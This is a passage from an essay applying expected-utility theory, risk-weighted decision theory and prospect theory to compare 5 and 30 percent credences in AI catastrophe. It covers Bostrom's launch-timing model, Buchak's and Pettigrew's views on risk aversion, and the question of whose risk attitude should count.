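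Each extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, so the ceiling on consumption doesn't limit the value of living longer. With Jones's discounting, an expected lifetime is worth 50 years at present, and it would be worth about 67 if the death rate halved. That gain would justify a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent, even if nobody became richer. Ruth should clearly accept these terms. Karl is almost exactly at break-even. With a γ of 2, he should refuse if AI brings 10 percent growth, where the cutoff is 29 percent, and accept if it brings infinite consumption, where the cutoff is 30.4 percent.

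*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats longer life as the main benefit. It assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that an AI far more capable than humans could reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching the AI kills everyone with probability p, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any p below 97 percent is acceptable. This is the break-even formula with years of life in place of utility. Even if AI only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 33 percent, and both Ruth and Karl should accept.

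But few people value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom observes that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He therefore adds diminishing returns, using a γ of 0.26, which he describes as typical of the health economics literature. This γ applies to quality-adjusted years of life, so it cannot be compared directly with Jones's γ for consumption. Because Bostrom's γ is below 1, the utility of a longer life has no ceiling. Leaving aside discounting and changes in quality, adding diminishing returns lowers the break-even probability only from 97 to 93 percent.

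A γ of 0.26 still implies that a person would take large gambles. With 40 years left, she would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for 80 years. If she would accept no more than a 5 percent chance, the same kind of utility function would give her a γ of about 0.93 and a break-even probability of 23 percent for a life of 1,400 years. She should then accept Ruth's risk and refuse Karl's. So Bostrom's very high cutoffs depend on how much people value a much longer life, which is hard to learn from choices about lives of ordinary length.

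Bostrom also assumes in several of his models that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. On Jones's scale, utility would have to reach 12, but it can't exceed 7 when γ is 2. Greater wealth could make life twice as good only if γ were below about 1.17. With a higher γ, most of the improvement would have to come from something other than consumption, such as better health.

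### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's main question is when to launch. In his simplest timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year while society waits, but research makes the launch safer. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's delay would then lower Ruth's risk by only half a percentage point, too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, but it would lower Karl's by three points, which is enough. With their credences in Bostrom's formula, Ruth should launch immediately, and Karl should wait about four and a half years, until the risk is just under 19 percent. Their best choices differ even though this model has no diminishing returns.

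With diminishing returns the delays become somewhat longer. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a version with a γ of 0.26, a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch. The best choice depends heavily on how fast safety improves:

| Safety progress | Initial risk of 5 percent | Initial risk of 20 percent | Initial risk of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
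| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10 percent a year | launch at once | wait 1.1 years, launch at 17.9 percent | wait 8.4 years, launch at 20.6 percent |
| 50 percent a year | wait 4.4 months, launch at 3.9 percent | wait 2.3 years, launch at 4.1 percent | wait 3.6 years, launch at 4.2 percent |

In the model, if safety never improves, launching is the best choice even at a 50 percent risk, but never at 80 percent. If safety improves rapidly, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 4 percent, even from very different starting risks. A risk worth taking if it were permanent can therefore be not worth taking today if waiting would reduce it.

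### Who counts

Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that many people, himself included, also care about future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. He also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

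Bostrom states openly that he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In reply to a critic, he has said that 97 percent is only the level of risk up to which a launch would raise the life expectancy of people now alive, under the assumptions of his simplest model, and that he doesn't mean it as an acceptable level of risk. He also writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. This answers the charge that he recommends a 97 percent gamble, but not Haggstrom's objection to leaving future people out.

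Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the cutoff. When Jones does this with a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

The second result depends on the population being able to grow. Jones illustrates it with a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who wants to maximize total utility should accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction. But if the world could support only the original population, births would have to fall by half. Fewer people would live longer lives, with no increase in the total years of life, so longer lifespans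 alone would justify no risk of extinction.

Jones's models also treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. But if a tenth of the population died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Jones acknowledges that many people regard the two risks as different, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

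## Giving bad outcomes extra weight: what the weighting functions do to 5 and 30 percent

Diminishing returns are only one source of caution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. The first can't tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys each of several cups as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at a very large gain. Expected utility theory can represent her caution only by treating her second cup as worth less to her than her first, though it isn't.

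Rank-dependent theories instead explain her caution by the extra weight she gives to worse outcomes. This weighting makes both risks worse, but it makes Karl's 30 percent risk less than six times as bad as Ruth's 5 percent risk.

### Why the weight depends on rank

The simplest way to weight probabilities is to replace each one by some function of itself, such as its square, before multiplying by utility. But this can lower the value of a prospect that has improved. Suppose the good future is worth 100, the bad one is worth 0, and Karl gives the good one a probability of 0.7. Squaring gives it a weight of 0.49, so his prospect is worth 49. Now suppose the good future has two versions, one worth 100 and the other 101, each with a probability of 0.35. Each version has a weight of only 0.1225, so the prospect is worth about 25, half what it was before, even though it is slightly better for Karl.

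Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, prove that if an outcome's weight depends only on its own probability, and the weights always add up to one, then each weight must equal the probability, which is expected utility again. Before the 1980s, psychologists and economists let the weights add up to something other than one, so their models could rank an option above another that was better in every respect.

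The economist John Quiggin proposed a solution in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982), in which the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. Diecidue and Wakker illustrate this with a pessimist who has equal chances of getting 30, 20 and 10. She might give half her attention to the 10 because it is the worst result, a third to the 20 and a sixth to the 30. If the 20 then changes to 0, the 10 is no longer the worst and gets less of her attention, although its probability has not changed.

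The value of a prospect is the utility of its worst outcome plus a weighted sum of the gains in utility from each outcome to the next better one. The weight on each gain is r(x), where x is the probability of getting that better outcome or one at least as good. The risk function r never decreases, and it goes from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose Karl expects catastrophe with a probability of 0.3, a disappointing future worth 60 with a probability of 0.2, and a good future worth 100 with a probability of 0.5. His expected utility is 62. If r(x) = x², the calculation is:

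1. The worst outcome is catastrophe, so start at 0.
2. He has a 0.7 chance of at least the disappointing future, which is an improvement of 60. Add 0.49 × 60, or 29.4.
3. He has a 0.5 chance of the good future, which is a further improvement of 40. Add 0.25 × 40, or 10.

The total is 39.4. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows that multiplying each outcome's value by its own weight and adding the results gives the same answer. Here the weights are 0.51 for catastrophe, 0.24 for the disappointing future and 0.25 for the good future, and the total is again 39.4.

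A function like x² is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards. Someone with a convex function is risk-avoidant. The less likely an improvement is, the less weight she gives it relative to its probability. Someone with a concave function, such as the square root, is risk-inclined.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in full in a 2013 book, uses the same formula. Easwaran explains that Quiggin meant to describe how people choose, while Buchak's theory is about how they may rationally choose. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that what a person should do depends on her values, her beliefs and a further decision about how far to accept the risk of something worse for the chance of something better. The risk function represents that decision.

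The extra weight on bad outcomes is therefore not a pessimistic belief. With r(x) = x², a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome has a weight of 0.0975, which looks like a credence of almost 10 percent. But a 5 percent chance of the best outcome has a weight of only 0.0025. If Ruth believed that 5 percent events happened about twice that often, she would give extra weight to the good ones too.

### Why risk avoidance brings the ratio below six

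If catastrophe is worth 0 and the good future is worth G, the formula values the future at r(1 − p)G. The risk lowers the future's value by (1 − r(1 − p))G, so the weight of catastrophe is 1 − r(1 − p). The figures for Ruth and Karl below come from putting their credences into this formula, not from a published study.

| Risk function | Weight of a 5 percent risk | Weight of a 30 percent risk | Ratio |
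|---|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-inclined) | 0.025 | 0.163 | 6.5 |
| x (expected utility) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| x² (risk-avoidant) | 0.0975 | 0.51 | 5.2 |
| x⁵ (very risk-avoidant) | 0.226 | 0.832 | 3.7 |

The chance of surviving the same risk twice in a row is (1 − p)². A person whose function is x² therefore values the future as an expected utility maximiser would if humanity had to survive the risk twice, and with x⁵ it is as if humanity had to survive it five times. Two rounds of a 5 percent risk add up to almost 10 percent. Two rounds of a 30 percent risk add up to 51 percent rather than 60, because doubling 30 would count the cases where both rounds would end in catastrophe twice. The weighting therefore multiplies a larger risk by a smaller factor.

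The same thing happens with every convex function, and the proof is short:

1. The number 0.95 lies five sixths of the way from 0.70 to 1. In other words, 0.95 = (1/6) × 0.70 + (5/6) × 1.
2. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Since r(1) = 1, it follows that r(0.95) is at most (1/6) × r(0.70) + 5/6.
3. Subtracting both sides from 1 shows that 1 − r(0.95) is at least (1/6) × (1 − r(0.70)).

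Karl's risk therefore gets at most six times the weight of Ruth's, and less than that if the curve bends anywhere between 0.70 and 1. It gets at least as much weight as Ruth's, because r never decreases.

To get a ratio above six, the curve has to bend the other way somewhere between 0.70 and 1. A square root function bends that way throughout, but it gives both risks less weight than expected utility theory does, especially Ruth's. A curve can also bend both ways. Someone who gave a 5 percent risk a weight of 0.06 and a 30 percent risk a weight of 0.50 would be giving both more weight than expected utility theory does, and the ratio would be above eight. But she would then care less, on average, about each of the first five percentage points of risk than about each of the next 25. That attitude differs from Buchak's risk avoidance and needs a separate defence.

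Extra caution increases the difference between Karl's situation and Ruth's, but not the ratio. On the scale where G is 100, the difference is 25 under expected utility, about 41 with x² and about 61 with x⁵.

How much extra weight a person can reasonably give to bad outcomes is a matter of judgement. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that it isn't unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. A person who does so has r(0.5) = 1/6. Many curves pass through that point, but if hers is a power of x, the exponent is about 2.6. The 5 and 30 percent risks then have weights of 0.124 and 0.602, so Karl's is still about 4.9 times as bad. On this measure, x⁵ is well beyond the limit.

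The most extreme rule, "maximin", judges each option only by its worst possible outcome. Ruth's and Karl's futures could both end in extinction, so under maximin they are equally bad and the ratio is one. Buchak's theory excludes maximin because the theory requires every possible improvement to count for something. Easwaran found a variant that avoids the tie by giving the worst outcome infinite weight while still counting the better ones. Under this variant, an option that rules out extinction beats any gamble with some chance of it, but a 5 percent risk is still better than a 30 percent one.

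All these weights apply only if catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, because the extra weight goes to whatever ranks lowest, not to extinction as such. With x², a 5 percent chance of extinction has a weight of 0.0975, but that would fall to 0.0675 if there were also a 30 percent chance of something worse.

### What a percentage point is worth

With a curved risk function, a percentage point is no longer worth the same to Ruth and Karl.

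| Risk function | From 5 to 4 percent | From 30 to 29 percent |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.0051G | 0.0060G |
| x | 0.01G | 0.01G |
| x² | 0.0191G | 0.0141G |
| x⁵ | 0.0416G | 0.0124G |

With x², Ruth should be willing to give up about a third more than Karl for the same one-point cut in risk, and with x⁵ more than three times as much. The last point, from 1 percent to zero, is worth the most, 0.0199G with x². The value of a point depends on the slope of r, which Easwaran calls the marginal risk-weighting and considers easier to work with than r itself. A convex function is steepest near certainty. With x², a point is worth more than under expected utility when the risk is below about 50 percent, and less when the risk is higher.

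Karl rates his situation as over five times as bad as Ruth rates hers, yet he values an identical reduction in risk less than she does. This is a problem for the argument that extra weight on bad outcomes shows why a high risk needs special effort.

If a measure instead removes a fraction of the risk, Karl still gains more than Ruth, but by a smaller multiple than without the weighting. With x², removing a tenth of the risk is worth 4.5 times as much to him as to her, instead of six times.

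Risk avoidance can also change which measures Ruth should take. Suppose the good future is worth 100 and a measure halves the risk but sacrifices 5 units of value. Under expected utility, the cutoff for taking it is a 10 percent risk, so Ruth rejects it. With x², the measure raises the weight on the good future from 0.95² to 0.975², a gain of 4.8, which almost makes up for the 5 units lost. The cutoff falls to about 5.2 percent, or to 4.9 if the 5 units are lost only in futures where people survive. Karl gains 23 with x² and 15 under expected utility, so he should take the measure either way, and the extra weight changes the verdict only for credences near Ruth's.

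### Whether to accept the risk

Going ahead with a risky technology is better than choosing a safe future worth S if r(1 − p)G is more than S. With r(x) = x², the break-even probability is 1 − √(S/G) instead of 1 − S/G.

In Jones's one-off gamble with log utility, the safe future is worth 6 and the good one 10. Weighting by x² lowers the break-even probability of catastrophe from 40 to 22.5 percent. Going ahead is then worth 9.0 to Ruth, who puts the risk at 5 percent and still accepts, and 4.9 to Karl, who puts it at 30 percent and now refuses. Risk avoidance can therefore separate the two credences by moving the cutoff to a point between them, even though it reduces the ratio of their weights.

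The curvature needed for this is modest. If r is a power of x, Karl refuses once the exponent is above about 1.4, and Ruth only once it is close to 10. At an exponent of 2.6, which matches Buchak's suggested limit, the cutoff is a risk of about 18 percent. Ruth should accept this gamble at any exponent Buchak would call reasonable, while Karl's answer depends on how risk-avoidant he is.

The terms of the gamble matter as much as the risk function, though. With a γ of 3 and unlimited consumption on offer, the risk function x² lowers the cutoff from 7.7 to 3.9 percent. The two kinds of caution compound, so Ruth now refuses the gamble and agrees with Karl again.

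Diminishing returns and extra weight on bad outcomes both lead people to turn down gambles, so it is easy to count the same caution twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that explaining all such caution by diminishing returns can have absurd consequences. Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

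A slightly curved risk function explains the small refusal without implying the absurd one. If she values every dollar equally and r(0.5) = 0.47, she refuses the $100 bet, because −100 + 0.47 × 210 is just below zero, but accepts the $1,000 bet if the possible gain exceeds about $1,130. If her curve is a power of x, the exponent is only about 1.09, and a 30 percent risk of catastrophe is 5.9 times as bad for her as a 5 percent one. Read this way, ordinary caution about small bets hardly affects the comparison between Ruth and Karl.

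### The certainty effect

The best-known evidence that people don't weight outcomes by their probabilities comes from a problem the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Mogensen presents it as a lottery with a hundred tickets and two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

| | Tickets 1 to 89 | Tickets 90 to 99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
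| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer B to A and C to D. Within each pair, the first 89 tickets pay the same under both options, so under the independence axiom they shouldn't affect the choice. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

No utilities can make both preferences fit expected utility theory. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1, preferring B to A requires $5 million to have a utility below 1.1, and preferring C to D requires it to be above 1.1. With r(x) = x², both preferences fit as long as the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. The one percent chance of nothing in A has a weight of about 0.02, because it lowers the chance of winning something from 100 to 99 percent.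 Moving from C to D raises that chance from 10 to 11 percent, and the extra point has a weight of only 0.0021.

*Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes the certainty effect, which is people's tendency to give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable, compared with outcomes that are certain. It makes them avoid risk when they could have a sure gain, and seek it when the alternative is a sure loss. Applied to catastrophe, the effect suggests that people would pay far more to remove the last percentage point of risk than one from the middle of the range.

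### How people weight 5 and 30 percent

Prospect theory describes how people behave, not how they rationally should. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weight the probabilities by a curve. The original version weighted the probability of each outcome separately. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) replaced it with a cumulative version, in which an outcome's weight also depends on its rank, as in Quiggin's theory, and gains and losses can have different curves.

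To estimate the curves, they asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between a gamble and a list of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched from the gamble to the sure amount showed what the gamble was worth to her. The curve that fitted the typical choices about losses was

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

If catastrophe counts as a loss from the good future, this formula gives Ruth's 5 percent a weight of about 0.11 and Karl's 30 percent a weight of about 0.33. That more than doubles her figure but barely changes his, so the ratio between them is only 2.9. Prospect theory also makes losses count for more than equal gains, but that multiplies both figures by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same.

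The certainty effect is clear on this curve. Cutting the risk from 1 percent to zero reduces its weight by 0.040, compared with 0.014 for a cut from 5 to 4 percent and 0.007 for a cut from 30 to 29. Expected utility values these cuts equally when the damage is the same. A person who followed the curve would instead pay about twice as much to remove one point of Ruth's risk as one point of Karl's, and about six times as much to remove the last point.

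The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another formula with a similar shape, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α at 0.65, a value that fits typical data, it gives 5 and 30 percent weights of 0.13 and 0.32, a ratio of 2.5. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* explains that curves of this kind produce a fourfold pattern. People seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and avoid it when they have a small chance of a loss or a large chance of a gain. The same person may therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which had long puzzled economists.

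The ratios of 2.9 and 2.5 depend on the formulas, but a ratio below six holds under much weaker assumptions. In an experiment whose abstract is reproduced on SciSpace, Wu and Gonzalez tested the shape of the curve without assuming anything about how people value money. They used "ladders" of questions that differed only in a consequence common to both options, like the first 89 tickets in Allais's problem. They found that the curve was concave up to a probability of about 0.40 and convex above it. The proof above requires the curve for good outcomes to be convex only between 0.70 and 1, which this curve is. If people see catastrophe as a loss and weight losses by a curve of the same shape, the curve must instead be concave between 0 and 0.30, which it also is.

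However, Diecidue and Wakker cite experiments by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues that contradict the usual shape of the weighting function. And the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study chose between sums of a few hundred dollars at most, with the odds stated, so their choices are weak evidence of how people weight an uncertain chance of extinction.

The weights also depend on how the risk is described. Suppose Ruth and Karl think of the good future as something they might gain instead of something they might lose. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, which has an exponent of 0.61, gives a 95 percent chance of the good future a weight of 0.79 and a 70 percent chance a weight of 0.53. These fall short of 1, the weight of certainty, by 0.21 and 0.47. Karl's risk is then only about 2.3 times as bad as Ruth's, although neither the probabilities nor the outcomes have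 changed.

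## Whether extra weight on bad outcomes is rational, and for whom

Many people give bad outcomes extra weight, but that doesn't show it is rational. If it is a mistake, Karl's 30 percent risk is six times as bad as Ruth's 5 percent risk. If it is rational, someone still has to decide whose attitude to risk should count when a choice affects everyone, including people not yet born.

### The case for leaving it to the individual

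Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, yet it seems quite rational for her to choose the first. A barely curved risk function, such as x to the power 1.03, is enough to permit that choice.

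The argument behind the example has four steps.

1. Sheila's values determine how good each outcome is. For her, 100 new birds are twice as good as 50.
2. Her values don't determine how she should choose when she doesn't know which outcome she will get. That is a question about means, not ends.
3. Taking the average is one answer, but gambles with the same average can have very different best and worst cases, and a person may care about that.
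4. Neither her values nor her evidence settle how much she should care, so within limits it is up to her.

Buchak argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes can be rational. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) describes her view that a person's risk attitude is their own judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and utility and still rationally disagree about whether to go ahead with AI.

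Allais's lottery supports the third step because many people violate the independence axiom in it without feeling they have made a mistake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a simpler version. A woman prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. As in the original lottery, no utilities fit both preferences.

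Buchak's theory allows this pattern, but only with some risk functions. Each option in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first. If the risk function is a power of x, this extra risk reduces the value of both options by the same factor, so the preference can't reverse. A function halfway between x and x² allows the reversal if the gain in utility from $3 million is between 2.5 and 2.67 times the gain from $1 million.

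Expected utility theory can also accommodate such choices if the outcomes are described more fully. Mogensen traces this idea to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing when that was likely anyway. This may well explain some people's choices about money, but it can't justify extra weight on extinction, because nobody would be left to regret the choice.

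### Paying for what was free

The main argument that rationality requires independence uses sequences of choices. A "money pump" is a series of offers that leads a person to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew the offers in advance. Gustafsson argues that anyone whose preferences violate independence is vulnerable to one.

This example adapts his argument to AI with invented numbers. Suppose Anna decides for a society, and her risk function is x². The good future is worth 100, catastrophe 0, and a safe future without the technology 60. The technology has an even chance of being harmless, and otherwise carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. She will learn from a study which is true before she has to decide.

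| Plan | Possible results | Expected utility | Value to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead whatever the study finds | 85 percent good future, 15 percent catastrophe | 85 | 72.25 |
| Go ahead only if the technology is harmless | 50 percent good future, 50 percent safe future | 80 | 70 |

Before the study, Anna prefers to go ahead whatever it finds. But if it finds the 30 percent risk, going ahead will be worth only 49 to her, and she will choose the safe future at 60. She can foresee this, so unless she can bind herself, she actually faces the prospect worth 70. If someone offers to commit her to going ahead, in exchange for making every outcome worth 1 less, she should accept, because that is worth 71.25. She then ends up with 1 less in every outcome than if she had simply gone ahead without the commitment. An expected utility maximiser would stick to the plan without being bound, because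 going ahead is worth 70 to him even if the study finds the risk.

Anna would also prefer not to have the study, even if it were free. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report that Buchak defends such choices on the grounds that free information can carry a risk of being misleading. A correct warning would lead Anna to refuse a technology that would have turned out well seven times in ten. That makes her reluctance easier to understand, but it is still hard to accept a theory under which a society should sometimes not find out whether a technology is dangerous.

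One reply is that Anna should be "resolute", which means making the plan to go ahead and keeping to it. Gustafsson cites Buchak for a version in which a person follows her plan even when she would now prefer not to. He objects that if her preferences already reflect everything she cares about, acting against them is irrational. Her reason for adopting the plan was to avoid the prospect worth 70, and that reason is gone once the study has found the risk. In another version, adopting the plan changes her preferences. Gustafsson answers that needing to give up her original preferences to avoid exploitation suggests they were irrational.

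His argument assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A defender of Buchak can reject that assumption because it is close to independence itself. But being resolute is harder for a society than for an individual, because a government that plans to go ahead whatever a study finds can't count on its successor to keep to that plan. The problem arises only when a decision is made in stages. If Anna faced the 30 percent risk as a single choice, nobody could exploit her for refusing it.

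### Whether caution fades in the long run

Going ahead whatever the study finds is worth 72.25 to Anna if she considers the final outcomes directly, but only 61.75 if she first values the risky case at 49 and then weighs it against the harmless case at 100. Mogensen credits Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg with showing that Buchak's theory gives conflicting values when outcomes are grouped differently. The theory therefore has to use final outcomes, which settle everything the person cares about.

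Final outcomes include the results of all the other gambles in a person's life, and caution tends to fade when many gambles are taken together. If Sheila's risk function is x², the risky reserve is worth only 25 species to her, compared with the certain 49. But if she plans 100 such trips as a package, and their results are independent, good and bad trips largely cancel out and the risky reserve is worth about 47 species a trip. With more than about 800 trips, it is worth more than 49, and she should choose it every time, as expected utility theory recommends.

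Some argue that because every decision is one of a very long series, theories that allow risk aversion give the same advice as expected utility theory in nearly all practical cases, so one might as well accept the simpler theory. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, concludes that these arguments fail and that facing a long series of decisions does not rule out risk aversion.

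Even if they succeeded for ordinary decisions, they wouldn't apply to extinction. Suppose a thousand separate planets each faced Karl's 30 percent risk, and someone with the risk function x² cared about their total value. About 700 planets would almost certainly survive, so the loss per planet would be 30.8, close to the expected loss of 30. For a single planet the loss is 51. With Ruth's risk, the loss per planet would be 5.4, compared with 9.75 for a single planet. The ratio between Karl's loss and Ruth's would rise from 5.2 to 5.7, most of the way back to six.

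The long-run argument is weakest for the risk that Ruth and Karl disagree about, because the other gambles in people's lives are too small to offset the loss of the only planet humanity has. Dividing the risk into many smaller ones doesn't help either. A 1 percent risk of extinction every year for 36 years adds up to about 30 percent, and good years can't make up for a bad one because a single failure ends everything.

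### Whose attitude to risk should count

If risk attitudes are up to the individual, a government or company can't just apply its leader's attitude to everyone else. Buchak proposes that someone choosing for a person whose risk attitude is unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks one should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

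Nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. In Jones's one-off gamble with log utility, roughly the most caution Buchak considers reasonable puts the cutoff at a risk of about 18 percent. By that standard, society should go ahead if Ruth's estimate is right and refuse if Karl's is, regardless of their own attitudes to risk.

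Pettigrew thinks this default is too strong. It would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would object. He prefers to give cautious people extra weight without letting them decide everything. In his example, eight roped climbers reach a dangerous section, and the leader can't consult the others. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a fall would seriously injure them all. But he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations despite the objections of a very cautious minority.

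He suggests averaging people's risk functions, counting the cautious ones more heavily. Suppose three of the eight climbers had the risk function x², the other five maximised expected utility, and each cautious climber counted double. The group would then give a 5 percent risk of the worst outcome a weight of 0.076 and a 30 percent risk a weight of 0.415, about 5.5 times as much.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's risk attitudes should count, except perhaps when we act as their legal proxy or elected representative. If a risk attitude is only a judgement about how to pursue one's goals, it doesn't show what is in a person's interest. They think consent explains the climbing case better, because the leader would be exposing the others to serious harm without their agreement. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient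 without first finding out how the patient feels about gambles in general.

People alive today could consent to the risk of AI catastrophe, or refuse it, through some political process, but future people can't. A rule based on consent therefore needs a further principle to cover them.

### When caution favours extinction

In the cases so far, extra weight on the worst outcome has made people more reluctant to risk extinction. Pettigrew shows that it can have the opposite effect if another outcome is worse than extinction. He imagines four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

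| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | almost 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 percent |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or one that raises it by the same amount by working toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either way, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. Lowering the risk of extinction makes both the happy and the miserable futures more likely, but the happy one is already a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. The first charity therefore adds about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation.

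Now suppose the donor's risk function is x to the power 1.5. This is moderate caution, since she would choose 36 new birds for certain over Sheila's even chance of 100. The long happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the long miserable one about 15 in 100 million, so the miserable future's weight rises from a hundredth of the happy one's to almost five times as much. On these numbers, if the exponent is above about 1.4, the donor should prefer the charity that makes extinction more likely.

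Pettigrew finds that changing the initial probability of extinction doesn't affect this result, so it would apply to both Ruth and Karl. The result does depend on the exponent and on the value of the long happy future. With an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if art, science and other achievements make that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, even an eightfold increase isn't enough to reverse it. Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction, and he says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of the assumptions behind it.

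The result depends heavily on how improbable the long happy future is. A convex risk function greatly reduces the weight of a one-in-100,000 chance of something wonderful. But if catastrophe is the only alternative, the good future has a probability of 95 percent for Ruth and 70 percent for Karl, and x² still gives it weights of about 0.90 and 0.49.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Mogensen objects to the way Pettigrew combines people's attitudes to risk. In an earlier version of his paper, he considers two people who each have a welfare of 5 and the risk function x². A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so both would rather keep their 5. But total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so a rule that applies their shared risk function to the total would impose the toss on them, even though the rule is meant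 to respect their attitudes to risk.

Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justified to the people affected, while morality settles which outcomes are good. Mogensen answers that someone who cares only about producing good outcomes has no reason to favour those people's risk functions. Mogensen argues that the reason to favour them must instead be respect for the people, and that it would be odd to respect their attitudes to risk but ignore what they all want.

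The obvious alternative, working out how good a gamble is for each person and then adding up the results, fails when the gamble affects who will exist, because a person who is never born has no level of welfare. One could count each person's prospects only on the assumption that she exists, but Mogensen shows that this has strange results. In his example, adding a person with a life worth living to one possible outcome, and changing nothing else, lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56. The cause is again the grouping of outcomes that Thoma and Weisberg identified.

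Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect their attitudes to risk. They imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other. Decisions about AI could also change who is born and how they feel about risk.

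They also argue that even a very cautious person shouldn't try to hasten extinction. Preventing a miserable future directly, for example by reducing the risk of permanent totalitarianism, is better because people would survive to have better lives. Almost nobody would agree to end humanity voluntarily, and the realistic means, such as war or a rush to build dangerous AI, could make a miserable future more likely. An advanced AI, for instance, might take power from people without killing them. This is a strong practical objection, but in theory extinction could still be the more cautious option.

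### Which outcome is worst

The same possibility affects what a reduction in risk is worth to Ruth and Karl. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and survival brings either a good future, worth 100, or a miserable one, worth −100. The table shows the gain from lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The numbers are invented to show the direction of the effect.

| Chance of misery if humanity survives | Expected utility, both | Ruth with x² | Karl with x² |
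|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +0.98 | +1.85 | +1.36 |
| 40 percent | +0.20 | +0.19 | −0.07 |
| 50 percent | 0 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

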